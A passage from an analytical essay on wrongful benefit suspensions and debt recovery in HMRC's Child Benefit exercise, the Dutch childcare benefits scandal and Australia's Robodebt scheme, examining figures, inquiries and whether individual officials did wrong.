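HMRC's main warning came from telephone calls, which were hard to interpret because it expected more calls as it opened more enquiries. Calls as a share of active enquiries were a better guide, but rapid growth in enquiries probably held that share down, because many families had only just received their letters. The share fell to 4% in the first week of the expansion, reached 13% two weeks later and then barely moved until HMRC stopped opening enquiries. HMRC also tracked complaints, but it counted them for Child Benefit as a whole, and the total did not rise. It had no direct measure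 of how the exercise affected claimants.

HMRC says it realised around mid-October that it had to act. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most of any week. It changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, which is fairly quick for a large department, but it opened almost 10,000 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October alone.

### How many families were eligible

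In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (about 72%) as eligible by the end of December, a figure that is still quoted (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, transcript, 2026). HMRC had found 1,109 ineligible, and about 5,600 cases were still open. The National Audit Office, using data from April, reported that 59% were eligible and 38% were ineligible.

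A counting error accounted for part of the difference. Marks corrected the figures in a letter of 13 March. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises his explanation that HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened. In another letter in September, Marks (2026) gave the number of eligible claimants at the end of December as 12,800, about 4,200 fewer than he had told the committee, and the number of open cases as 10,000 rather than 5,600.

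Timing also affected the early results. Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, while people who had moved abroad might never reply, and HMRC took longer to close their cases. Only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, but by the end of February the proportion was 41%. Anyone who treated the December results as final would have thought the exercise far less accurate than it was.

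The remaining gap comes from how cases were classified. For April, HMRC counted about 9,500 ineligible claimants and the National Audit Office counted 9,010. The difference is almost exactly the 507 cases that HMRC had reopened because claimants disputed its decision, which the auditors listed as undecided. The auditors' 59% covers 14,156 claimants, of whom HMRC confirmed 8,829 as eligible and cleared 5,327 through a late payroll check.

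Marks reported that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with around 100 cases still open. The earlier figure of 17,000 is wrong. HMRC has presented the correction as good news because the exercise found more error and fraud than it had first reported. But HMRC had also overstated by a third the number of families it had wrongly suspended, and it took two months to correct the figure.

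The error rate was highest in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 claimants under enquiry (90%) were eligible. The chair of the Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, called the failure to foresee this an "egregious error". Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, replied that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few for anyone to notice. But an error rate near 90% would have stood out among 140 cases if someone had broken down the results by region. The payroll check may have hidden part of the problem by clearing employed parents first.

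### How much of the harm the missing check explains

HMRC removed the payroll check and then suspended child benefit for thousands of eligible families, but the figures do not show that removing the check caused the whole episode.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
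| Eligible claimants suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Eligible claimants as a share of suspensions | 39% | 59% |

If HMRC had run the pilot's process unchanged on the same 23,794 matches, the payroll check would have removed about 3,000 of them, at the pilot's rates. HMRC would have suspended payments for the other 20,800, including about 8,000 eligible families. More than half of the actual harm would therefore have occurred without the workshop's changes. That harm came from using, on a much larger scale, a method that wrongly stopped two payments for every three it rightly stopped.

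About 6,100 more eligible families lost payments than we would have predicted from the pilot. Moving the payroll check accounts for 3,000 of them at the pilot's rate, or 5,327 if we count everyone the late check cleared. The move therefore accounts for between 21% and 38% of all the eligible families who lost payments.

These are rough estimates. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the late check was less rigorous than the original and favoured claimants, so it may have cleared some people whom the pilot's officers would have pursued. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, a few of whom may not have been eligible. But the late check covered only enquiries that were still open, so it missed employed parents who had already proved their case.

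The five years of data may have made omitting the payroll check more harmful. Someone who spent a few months abroad in 2021 has had time to come home and find a job. A payroll check would easily detect that job, which could be one reason the check cleared 22% of matches in the rollout but only 13% in the pilot.

### Correction, compensation and restart

At the end of October 2025, HMRC stopped opening enquiries and trained its new staff to do a simplified payroll check. By mid-November this had restored the 5,327 payments. The workshop had ruled out the full check because inexperienced staff could not manage it, but the same kind of staff were doing the simplified version after a few weeks. A less demanding safeguard therefore seems to have been available from the start.

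HMRC also apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored. It had settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, which left about 1,000 families waiting into the new year. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, families had gone without payments.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of £63 each. Fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families received anything. HMRC cites the low total and the low number of complaints as evidence of how claimants fared. This is weak evidence, because a parent who had just answered 73 questions might reasonably not want to write to HMRC again, and HMRC itself says compensation mostly follows a complaint. Claimants also had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated.

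The exercise restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. HMRC made several changes:

- Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a decision.
- Staff check payroll records before opening an enquiry.
- The matching includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys.
- HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence.
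- The initial forms are much shorter, and HMRC no longer asks for letters from doctors and schools.

HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week in late April, and later moved the exercise into routine operation. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, about twice what 100 a week since March would have produced. Marks reported that almost half of the 650 cases closed so far were ineligible, and compared this with 39% in the first rollout. The comparison is premature while five-sixths of the cases are open. If eligible families again reply first, the final ineligible share will be higher, which would strengthen HMRC's case.

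The pressure to find savings remains. The first rollout saved about £60 million, whereas HMRC had originally expected £128 million in the first year. Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short of the £350 million forecast, and HMRC is working with the Home Office to limit the shortfall. One proposal is to lengthen the period of travel data searched, which was accidentally extended from 12 months to five years in 2025. Marks promises safeguards this time, including one to stop HMRC investigating people over absences that ended before they claimed.

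### Cavalier or merely empowered

The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Treasury Committee criticised HMRC's approach as "cavalier". HMRC gave the National Audit Office a milder explanation, saying that staff had "felt empowered" to change the process at a working level. Both descriptions can be true, since an organisation can be careless in how it gives people authority, as can the people who use it.

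There is a fairly strong case that the workshop's decision was careless. Marks told the Treasury Committee that the staff had judged that moving the check "would not have a material effect", but the pilot's figures gave reason to doubt this. The check had cleared 527 claimants for every 2,245 ineligible ones that HMRC found, and HMRC planned to find 20,475 in the first year. At that rate, moving the check would add about 4,800 wrongful suspensions. Anyone at the workshop who had these figures could easily have worked this out, so some of them may bear part of the blame under Thompson's test for pleas of ignorance.

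In their defence, they had not caused the staff shortage, and they moved the check rather than abolishing it. They could not take the obvious step of raising the problem with the person in charge of the exercise, because HMRC had not put anyone in charge. More senior people were responsible for that omission, and no public finding identifies them. Marks had been in the post for only about a month at the time of the workshop.

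Nobody has publicly accused any HMRC official of a crime or corruption over the suspensions. The National Audit Office names no culprit, but that does not clear anyone, because it set out to establish the facts and draw lessons. The Public Accounts Committee opened its own inquiry and took written evidence until 3 July 2026. It is examining how government can manage the risks of new anti-fraud methods, so its inquiry is not about individuals either.

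The claim that no one did wrong is most plausible for the temporary staff, who followed the process they were given, and for the review board, which stayed within its remit. It is least plausible for HMRC's decision to suspend payments before asking any questions. HMRC chose this approach deliberately, kept it after the pilot had stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families, and abandoned it within weeks once the press and MPs took an interest.

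## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Like HMRC, the Dutch tax authority stopped payments to families before asking them any questions, but it went much further. Until 2019 it made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance over small errors in their paperwork, and it branded many of them as fraudsters. More than 40,000 parents now count as victims. Parliamentary inquiries blamed nearly every institution involved, but prosecutors charged nobody, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2022.

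### How the authority selected parents

The Netherlands introduced childcare allowance in 2005. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the conditions, and the tax authority, part of the Ministry of Finance, pays parents in advance and checks the payments afterwards. In the early years its computers were so poor that a check could come five years after the payment. In 2013 the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected other benefits using false addresses, and ministers demanded a crackdown.

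*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath, describes the risk classification model that the tax authority used to select suspicious applications. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask parents for more documents. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality had been discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

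A model trained on incorrect applications can at best predict errors, and not every error is fraud. The model's ability to learn also does not create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, because people chose to include citizenship as an indicator and could have foreseen how the model might use it.

Staff also searched directly for particular nationalities. *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021), a decision by the Dutch prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie), describes searches in early 2014 for applicants with Ghanaian, Romanian or Bulgarian nationality. The Bulgarian search returned 363 people. Staff judged 246 of them risky, by criteria that remain unknown, and demanded documents from them. They stopped 77 allowances as a result.

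From November 2013 the authority also used a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). The 2020 committee's remit did not cover blacklists. A second inquiry by the House of Representatives found in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) that agencies had worsened the harm by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores.

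The case that first exposed the scandal, known as CAF 11, began with suspicions about a childminder agency and not with a risk score. CAF was a team that the authority set up in 2013 to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud on a large scale. In practice it pursued their customers:

1. The authority receives a tip that an agency may be fraudulent.
2. It stops the allowance of all the parents who use the agency, before examining any of them.
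3. It asks current and former customers for contracts, timesheets and receipts, including for earlier years.
4. If staff find a gap in a parent's papers, they set the allowance for that year at zero and reclaim what the authority has paid.

Officials called this the "80/20" approach. They guessed that 80% of the parents would deserve this treatment and that the other 20% would suffer it despite being innocent.

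A software limitation shaped the second step. The law let the authority suspend payments during an investigation under certain conditions, but its computer system could not record a suspension. Staff instead lowered the year's allowance to the amount already paid, which they called a "soft stop". In March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that this bypassed the rules on suspension.

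The authority also had a financial reason to find errors. Under a "business case" from 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recoup every year by reducing incorrect awards. It ran its benefits work on that basis until 2019.

### What a small error cost

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000 and she has to pay the other €2,000. When the authority checks, she can show she paid €1,500 of her share, but she has lost the receipts for the remaining €500.

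Under the all-or-nothing rule, she was entitled to nothing for that year and owed the full €10,000, normally repaid in 24 equal instalments of €417 a month. Under a proportionate rule, she would have kept €9,583, the allowance on the €11,500 of costs she could prove. She would then have owed €417 in total, the same as one monthly instalment. If she had the same gap in her records for each of four years, she owed €40,000 under the all-or-nothing rule.

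A parent who couldn't afford the instalments could ask for a personal plan. For example, if she owed €10,000 and paid €100 a month for two years, the authority would not pursue the remaining €7,600. But it refused personal plans to anyone it suspected of "malice or gross negligence", and it applied that label readily. Those parents had to repay everything, and if they failed, the authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

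### Victims and compensation

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed almost 70,000 parents and recognised 43,753 as victims, according to official answers to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000 in basic compensation, and the average is about €40,400. This compensation accounted for about €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion the whole recovery operation had cost by then.

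The recovery operation has had serious failures of its own. A quick first test rejected 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later accepted, equivalent to about a third of all recognised victims. Judges issued 17,937 orders requiring the recovery agency to decide a case by a fixed date, and the agency missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

Parents whose losses exceeded the basic sum can claim further damages. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and the government had settled 3,300 of these claims. It aims to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675. Four in five parents choose the foundation, where they can tell their story, although the ministry's online service takes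 about a third as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague also held the state liable to the children of one victim. The authority had reclaimed or withheld large sums from their mother over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court found the state could have foreseen the family's severe financial distress and had given too little weight to the children's interests. The court called the case exceptional and has yet to set the damages.

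### How each institution relied on the others

The 2024 inquiry by the House of Representatives concluded that all three branches of government had failed. The cabinet and parliament made bad laws and did not repair them, the agencies acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts knew about the consequences for people but did not protect them. MPs and journalists had also pushed for tougher action on fraud. The inquiry warned that the underlying patterns persist.

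The failures depended on each other. In 2004, advisers at the Council of State, which both advises on bills and judges disputes, recommended a hardship clause that would have let the authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the authority "should operate like a machine", in the words of the House of Representatives' 2020 report, because it had so many payments to make. MPs considered adding the clause themselves but dropped the matter.

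The authority then applied the law strictly and took cases to court to establish a precedent. The Council of State agreed with it, holding that the law left no room to count the costs a parent had demonstrably paid or to reduce a repayment, and overturned lower courts that had ruled otherwise. People cited the Council's support as one reason for leaving the practice alone. Another was that responsibility was split between ministries, with Social Affairs making the policy and Finance carrying it out.

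The strict reading of the law was a choice, which weakens the case for placing most of the blame on parliament. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its own case law and held that repayments had to be proportionate. It reinterpreted the existing law without waiting for parliament to change it. Some lower courts had already found room for a milder reading.

The authority's reliance on court rulings is also less innocent than it looks, because the authority had sought those rulings. The 2020 committee listed explanations for inaction, among them the court rulings, divided responsibilities and fear of cost, and wrote that they "can never be used as an excuse". That is a little too sweeping, because a caseworker who applied a rule that the highest court had repeatedly approved has a much better excuse than a director who went to court to have it approved, or a minister who could have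 proposed changing it.

### The ministry's complaint and the prosecutors' refusal

On 19 May 2020 the finance ministry's two state secretaries (junior ministers) reported the conduct of their own officials to the prosecution service. The complaint covered 2013 to 2017 and named no individuals. An internal memo, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Samenvatting beslissing OM om geen strafvervolging in te stellen*, explains that the ministry had never seen grounds for a complaint but had to seek a second opinion under political pressure. When the outside expert it consulted suspected crimes, the law obliged the ministry to report them.

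The Openbaar Ministerie refused to open a criminal investigation on 7 January 2021. It considered three offences:

- *Extortion by an official.* The official must demand or withhold money as owed to the treasury while knowing that it isn't owed. When staff stopped an allowance, they withheld money that the state owed to parents, which is a different thing. When they reclaimed money, the case law of the time told them that parents owed it.
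- *Coercion by abuse of authority.* The official must deliberately exceed their powers. Staff seemed to have believed that soft stops were lawful. In 2010 the National Ombudsman had found it acceptable to suspend payments to more than 1,700 parents during a fraud investigation. Even if staff should have known better, the prosecutors wrote, that would not prove intent.
- *Discrimination in the exercise of an office.* The searches by nationality amounted to indirect distinction by race. But the prosecutors argued that they affected only who was checked, and found no sign that staff judged foreign parents' claims by a stricter standard.

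The argument on discrimination is weak because it relies on the premise that a check is only an inconvenience. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a family that was checked could lose a year's allowance over a missing receipt. In CAF 11, 280 of the 309 parents lost at least one allowance after staff had examined their case. The Ministry of Social Affairs believed that most childminder agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. If errors were that common, who had to repay depended largely on whom the authority chose to check, even when staff applied one standard to everyone.

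### Why the state and its officials are immune

The prosecutors added that they could not have charged anyone even if they had found a crime. The Dutch state's criminal immunity developed in stages through case law.

In 1994 the Supreme Court stopped a prosecution of the state for polluting the soil at Volkel air base with kerosene. It reasoned that the state acts in the public interest and that ministers answer to parliament for what it does, so criminal liability for the state itself would not fit the system. Ministers can still face prosecution for offences in office.

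Two years later the Supreme Court extended the protection to officials who direct an immune body's conduct. Otherwise prosecutors could charge a manager over conduct for which the organisation itself was immune. In 2012 the appeal court in The Hague applied similar reasoning to officials accused of falsely understating the amount of asbestos in a ship, the *Otapan*. The officials shared the state's immunity because they had been carrying out their public task, had believed they were serving the public interest, and had not acted for personal gain. In 2015 the Senate rejected a bill to abolish the immunity of public bodies, although some other countries allow such bodies to be prosecuted.

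Under the *Otapan* test, whether an official can face trial depends on motive. An official can be tried for taking a bribe to stop one family's allowance, but not for stopping the allowances of a hundred families in the sincere belief that this is the way to fight fraud, even if the official expects twenty of those families to be innocent.

The prosecutors acknowledged that there might be thousands of case files they did not have. They saw no reason to ask for them, because officials seemed to have acted collectively against fraud and nothing suggested personal gain. They also said in advance that immunity would apply whatever new evidence emerged, unless it pointed to self-interest.

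In its memo, the Ministry of Finance called the decision not to prosecute well argued and advised its ministers to resist pressure to challenge it. The ministry said a challenge would start to look like a political witch hunt. Victims of the scandal challenged the decision themselves.

### The appeal court's ruling of July 2022

The Hague appeal court dismissed their complaint on 13 July 2022, but it disagreed with the prosecutors on discrimination. It found a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had committed that offence at least from 4 November 2013 to 2019, the period in which it used the FSV. Taxence, a Dutch tax news site, reports that the court found this because the authority had knowingly and deliberately processed the nationality or origin of childcare allowance applicants.

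The suspicion could not lead to a trial because the authority was immune as part of the state. Its conduct towards these complainants also dated from before 2016, which was too long ago to prosecute. The court agreed that there was no case for extortion, coercion or a further charge of false accusation. The next day, the state secretaries Van Rij and De Vries (2022) told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* that no further appeal was possible.

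The court also said that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It did not consider this enough to depart from settled case law, so it extended the state's immunity to the officials. They had believed they were acting in the public interest and had been entitled to believe it, because politicians wanted action against fraud and the administrative courts had long supported the hard line.

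That support was narrower than the court's reasoning implies. The rulings the prosecutors cited approved full repayment, not selection by nationality. When the Council of State first ruled expressly on soft stops, it found them unlawful.

Under the ruling, prosecutors cannot charge individual officials over the scandal unless evidence of self-interest emerges. The ruling does not establish whether any official was guilty, because the court held no trial and did not assess each official's conduct. The court found reasonable suspicion against the authority as a whole, but reasonable suspicion is only the threshold for an investigation. Somebody must have decided to record nationality and search by it, but the court did not identify that person or say what they knew in its ruling.

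The ruling also does not settle whether officials did wrong in ways short of a crime. An official can sincerely believe in fighting fraud and still be careless about who gets hurt, or break the civil service's rules. Immunity is a reason not to ask whether someone committed a crime, so the lack of convictions is not evidence that no one did wrong.

### What officials and ministers knew

There is considerable evidence that people in charge knew parents were suffering. These examples come from the 2020 report of the House of Representatives, except for the senior tax officials' knowledge, which the Openbaar Ministerie took from a government audit:

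| When | Who | What they had learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Lodewijk Asscher, minister of social affairs | His officials thought full repayment very severe for parents misled by offers of "free childcare" | He approved a project to close poor childminder agencies partly by stopping parents' allowances |
| By September 2013 | Senior tax officials | Staff were stopping allowances before investigating parents | The authority continued until 2016 |
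| December 2013 and June 2014 | Asscher | Victims wrote to him about the size of their repayments | He mentioned high repayments to MPs while proposing a new way of funding childcare |
| Late 2014 | Asscher and Eric Wiebes, state secretary for finance | Both heard about the all-or-nothing rule, and Asscher heard of the tax authority's own concerns | Wiebes asked questions but did not change the policy |
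| Late 2017 | Menno Snel, Wiebes's successor | The National Ombudsman had condemned the treatment of families in CAF 11 | He regarded it as an isolated case until 2019 |

The ministers said in their defence that they had not understood the methods or the scale. Wiebes received statistics on CAF's results but no account of how it obtained them. Frans Weekers, his predecessor, testified that he thought the team was going after criminal intermediaries and that he did not know it stopped parents' allowances en masse. Much of this fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, since each report sent up the hierarchy left out what would have alarmed its reader.

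The defence is weaker on Thompson's test of whether an executive should have known that such mistakes were probable. Weekers had told parliament that the new checks could affect law-abiding citizens, for instance by making them wait longer for payment. Asscher had an official memo in early 2013 about parents facing large repayments and asked no further questions. Each knew enough to see that he should find out how many families were in trouble. This is evidence of negligence, though not of intent to harm.

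Structural secrecy, in which no one hides anything, cannot explain everything that happened. The 2020 committee found that parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information. It concluded that information had been supplied "for the purpose of achieving a particular legal or political outcome". It also criticised how officials answered MPs' questions and freedom of information requests and compiled files for court cases. Some people had evidently chosen what to leave out, so the claim that no one did wrong is false in their case.

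The misinformation also undermines the case for immunity. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was immune from prosecution partly because ministers answer to parliament, but parliament cannot hold ministers to account for what it has not been told. Political accountability did work to some extent when Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but that was more than seven years after senior tax officials knew about the group stops. The resignation of the whole cabinet also does not show which of its members or their officials were at fault.

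Lower-ranking officials have had even less scrutiny. Parliament limited the 2020 committee to examining ministers and the most senior officials. The prosecutors could have investigated officials of any rank but never requested the files.

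## Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a method with no legal basis to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The scheme is the hardest case for the claim that an institution can fail without anyone in it doing wrong, because official inquiries found that 12 public servants had broken their professional code and that two had deliberately misled other officials. It is less clear whether the scheme would have stopped if those two had told the truth.

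### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight, so that help arrives when income is low. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often the entire financial year. Robodebt's data-matching program divided that total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average in each one.

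Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly declares that she now earns nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the first 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
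| Earnings in each of the last 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the last 13 fortnights | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid in each of the last 13 fortnights | $500 | $500 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,200 |

Income averaging can make a benefit recipient appear to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight for six months and to owe $5,720, including the 10% penalty that the government could add. Averaging is reliable only when someone's pay is steady throughout the period, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular pay.

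Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years matched its records against the tax office's, but it used the mismatches only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. This account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, whose overview is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

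Robodebt removed most of this work. Human Services planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years and intended most of them to run online with as little staff involvement as possible. It sent recipients the tax office's figure and left them to disprove it, which in effect made them the only human reviewers of the system's output. Anyone who couldn't disprove the figure, or who never replied, got a debt based on the average.

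Recipients were badly placed to prove what they had earned. They needed evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department sent letters to whatever address it had on file, and its staff had deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number to push people online. Replying did not necessarily help. The letter invited people to confirm their employer's name and the amount earned, and many did so because the annual total was right, but nobody warned them that the department would then average it.

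The department had evidence that this would happen on a large scale. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. But in September 2016 it went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, nearly four times HMRC's peak rate. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

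### Refunds and settlements

The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some went without food to pay, and families linked several suicides to the debts. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government it was bound to lose on the unjust enrichment claim in the victims' class action. It then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each, and cancelled debts worth another $1.751 billion.

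Two class action settlements followed. The Federal Court approved the first in June 2021, and victims received about $112 million in September 2022. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, the payments resembled interest on the money people had repaid. SBS reports that this settlement took no account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The victims' lawyers appealed.

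On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered for it, so the average payment should be about $3,800. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

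### Two officials who misled others

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. Human Services told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March did not mention averaging, and it stated that no legislation was required and that officials would assess income the same way as before.

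The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs the weeks in between. On 26 February Serena Wilson of Social Services told Malisa Golightly, a senior official at Human Services, that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, who worked under Golightly, told two Social Services officials that the proposal no longer involved averaging. He had a subordinate reword the proposal to match, but its substance had not changed. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, and the plan required about ten times as many, so the projected savings depended on averaging.

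Withnell told the Royal Commission that his department had abandoned averaging. He later told the NACC that the department had meant to average only as a last resort, after a full manual investigation. The NACC believed neither account. It found no sign that anyone had ordered him to lie, and thought Golightly had most likely demanded a solution and Withnell had been too worn down to resist. Witnesses described her as a bully and said few subordinates dared to bring her bad news. Her superiors overlooked this because she got results.

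Around Christmas 2016, soon after the mass mailing began, the press ran many stories about plainly wrong debts. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry.

According to the Royal Commission, Social Services first gave the Ombudsman a new opinion from one of its own lawyers. The lawyer wrote that the department could rely on averaging "as a last resort" and cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said that Human Services had since met the lawyers' concerns by letting recipients correct the tax office's figures. That had been part of the plan from the beginning. The NACC found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected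 the law, and ministers and officials then cited his report against anyone who questioned the scheme.

### Three inquiries with different results

The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. It also said the institutions that should have obstructed the scheme were ineffective, including the Ombudsman and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against officials' decisions. A sealed chapter contained adverse findings about six people, including Morrison, Withnell and Wilson. The government released it in 2026, after the resulting investigations ended, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports.

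The public service inquiry examined 16 people and found that 12 had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Its final report, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), omits their names. Only current employees could be penalised, and four received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Some of those who had already left might have lost their jobs if they had still been employed there.

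The NACC at first declined to investigate the six referrals. Its Inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest in that decision, and a retired judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision. The NACC then investigated, heard 39 witnesses in private, and published its conclusions on 11 March 2026.

| | Royal Commission (2023) | Australian Public Service Commission (2024) | NACC (2026) |
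|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How did the scheme begin, and why did it continue? | Did these officials break the code of conduct? | Did six people act corruptly in certain events of 2015, 2017 and 2018? |
| What it had to establish | For a referral, that the evidence might raise a corruption issue | Conduct below an objective standard, with no need to show intent | Dishonesty, partiality, or another form of corrupt conduct |
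| Result | Adverse findings about six people | 97 breaches by 12 people | Two people corrupt, four not |
| Consequences | Referrals to other bodies | Penalties for four current employees | No penalties and no referrals for prosecution |

The public service inquiry and the NACC disagree less than they appear to, because they were trying to prove different things. Both used the same standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, with stronger evidence needed for graver allegations. But an official who sincerely believes in a scheme and never checks whether it is legal may breach the duty of care and diligence without being corrupt. Of the 97 breaches, 42 were of that duty and 38 concerned the values and reputation of the public service. The other 17 concerned honesty and integrity, or giving false or misleading information.

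For example, the commissioner announced that Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, had committed 12 breaches, and only one of the anonymous cases has 12. That case includes no breach of the rules on honesty or misleading information. If the case is hers, it is consistent with the NACC's finding that she was not corrupt.

But seven of the 12 people breached at least one of the rules on honesty or misleading information. More people therefore fell short on candour than the NACC's two, although the code does not require proof that they meant to deceive.

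Other disagreements are about what happened. The Royal Commission found that Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, dishonestly chose not to tell her superiors in 2017 that averaging was unlawful. The NACC interprets its law as making it corrupt to perform an official duty dishonestly. Because it cleared Musolino, it must have rejected the finding of dishonesty or considered it insufficiently proved.

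The inquiries also differ on Withnell. The Royal Commission concluded that he intended to mislead Cabinet. The NACC agreed that he had lied to Social Services, but thought he might by then have come to believe that the scheme needed no legislation, in which case he did not intend to mislead Cabinet on that point.

The evidence had also changed, because Withnell made admissions to the NACC that he had not made to the Royal Commission. In 2017 the consultancy PwC completed a critical report on the scheme but never delivered it, although Human Services paid the final invoice of about $470,000. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to provide it, in order to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The NACC demanded records from PwC and Human Services but found nothing in writing to explain why PwC had held the report back, which left only people's memories of conversations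 from eight years earlier.

The economist John Quiggin argues in *The case for abolishing the NACC* (2026) that the anti-corruption law, as the NACC interprets it, gives the commission little capacity to act against politicians and senior officials. The Robodebt outcome partly supports his argument. The NACC did find two senior officials corrupt, but it imposed no penalty on either. Its investigation covered only the events the Royal Commission had referred, so it left out some of the department's worst conduct, including its response to the tribunal rulings.

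### Whether honesty would have stopped the scheme

If Withnell had told the truth in February 2015, Social Services would have known that the proposal still relied on averaging. The department had already said in writing that averaging required legislation, and Morrison had accepted that legislation might be necessary. Such a law would have changed people's entitlements retrospectively, and the Royal Commission thought it was certain to meet opposition in parliament. Senior officials generally believed the government was reluctant to propose measures the Senate might reject. Without Withnell's deception, the scheme would probably have struggled to reach Cabinet in that form a month later.

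But the long earlier practice of averaging gave honest officials a way to reach the same result. Two of Withnell's subordinates, Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, reasoned that because staff had always averaged when they could find nothing better, the department could also average when a recipient didn't reply, without a new law. This overlooks the difference between investigating without finding evidence and not investigating. The NACC nevertheless accepted that the two men held the view sincerely, and thought Golightly did too. None of them properly understood the rule that benefits depend on each fortnight's actual income. If Withnell had been honest, he could have put their argument to Social Services openly.

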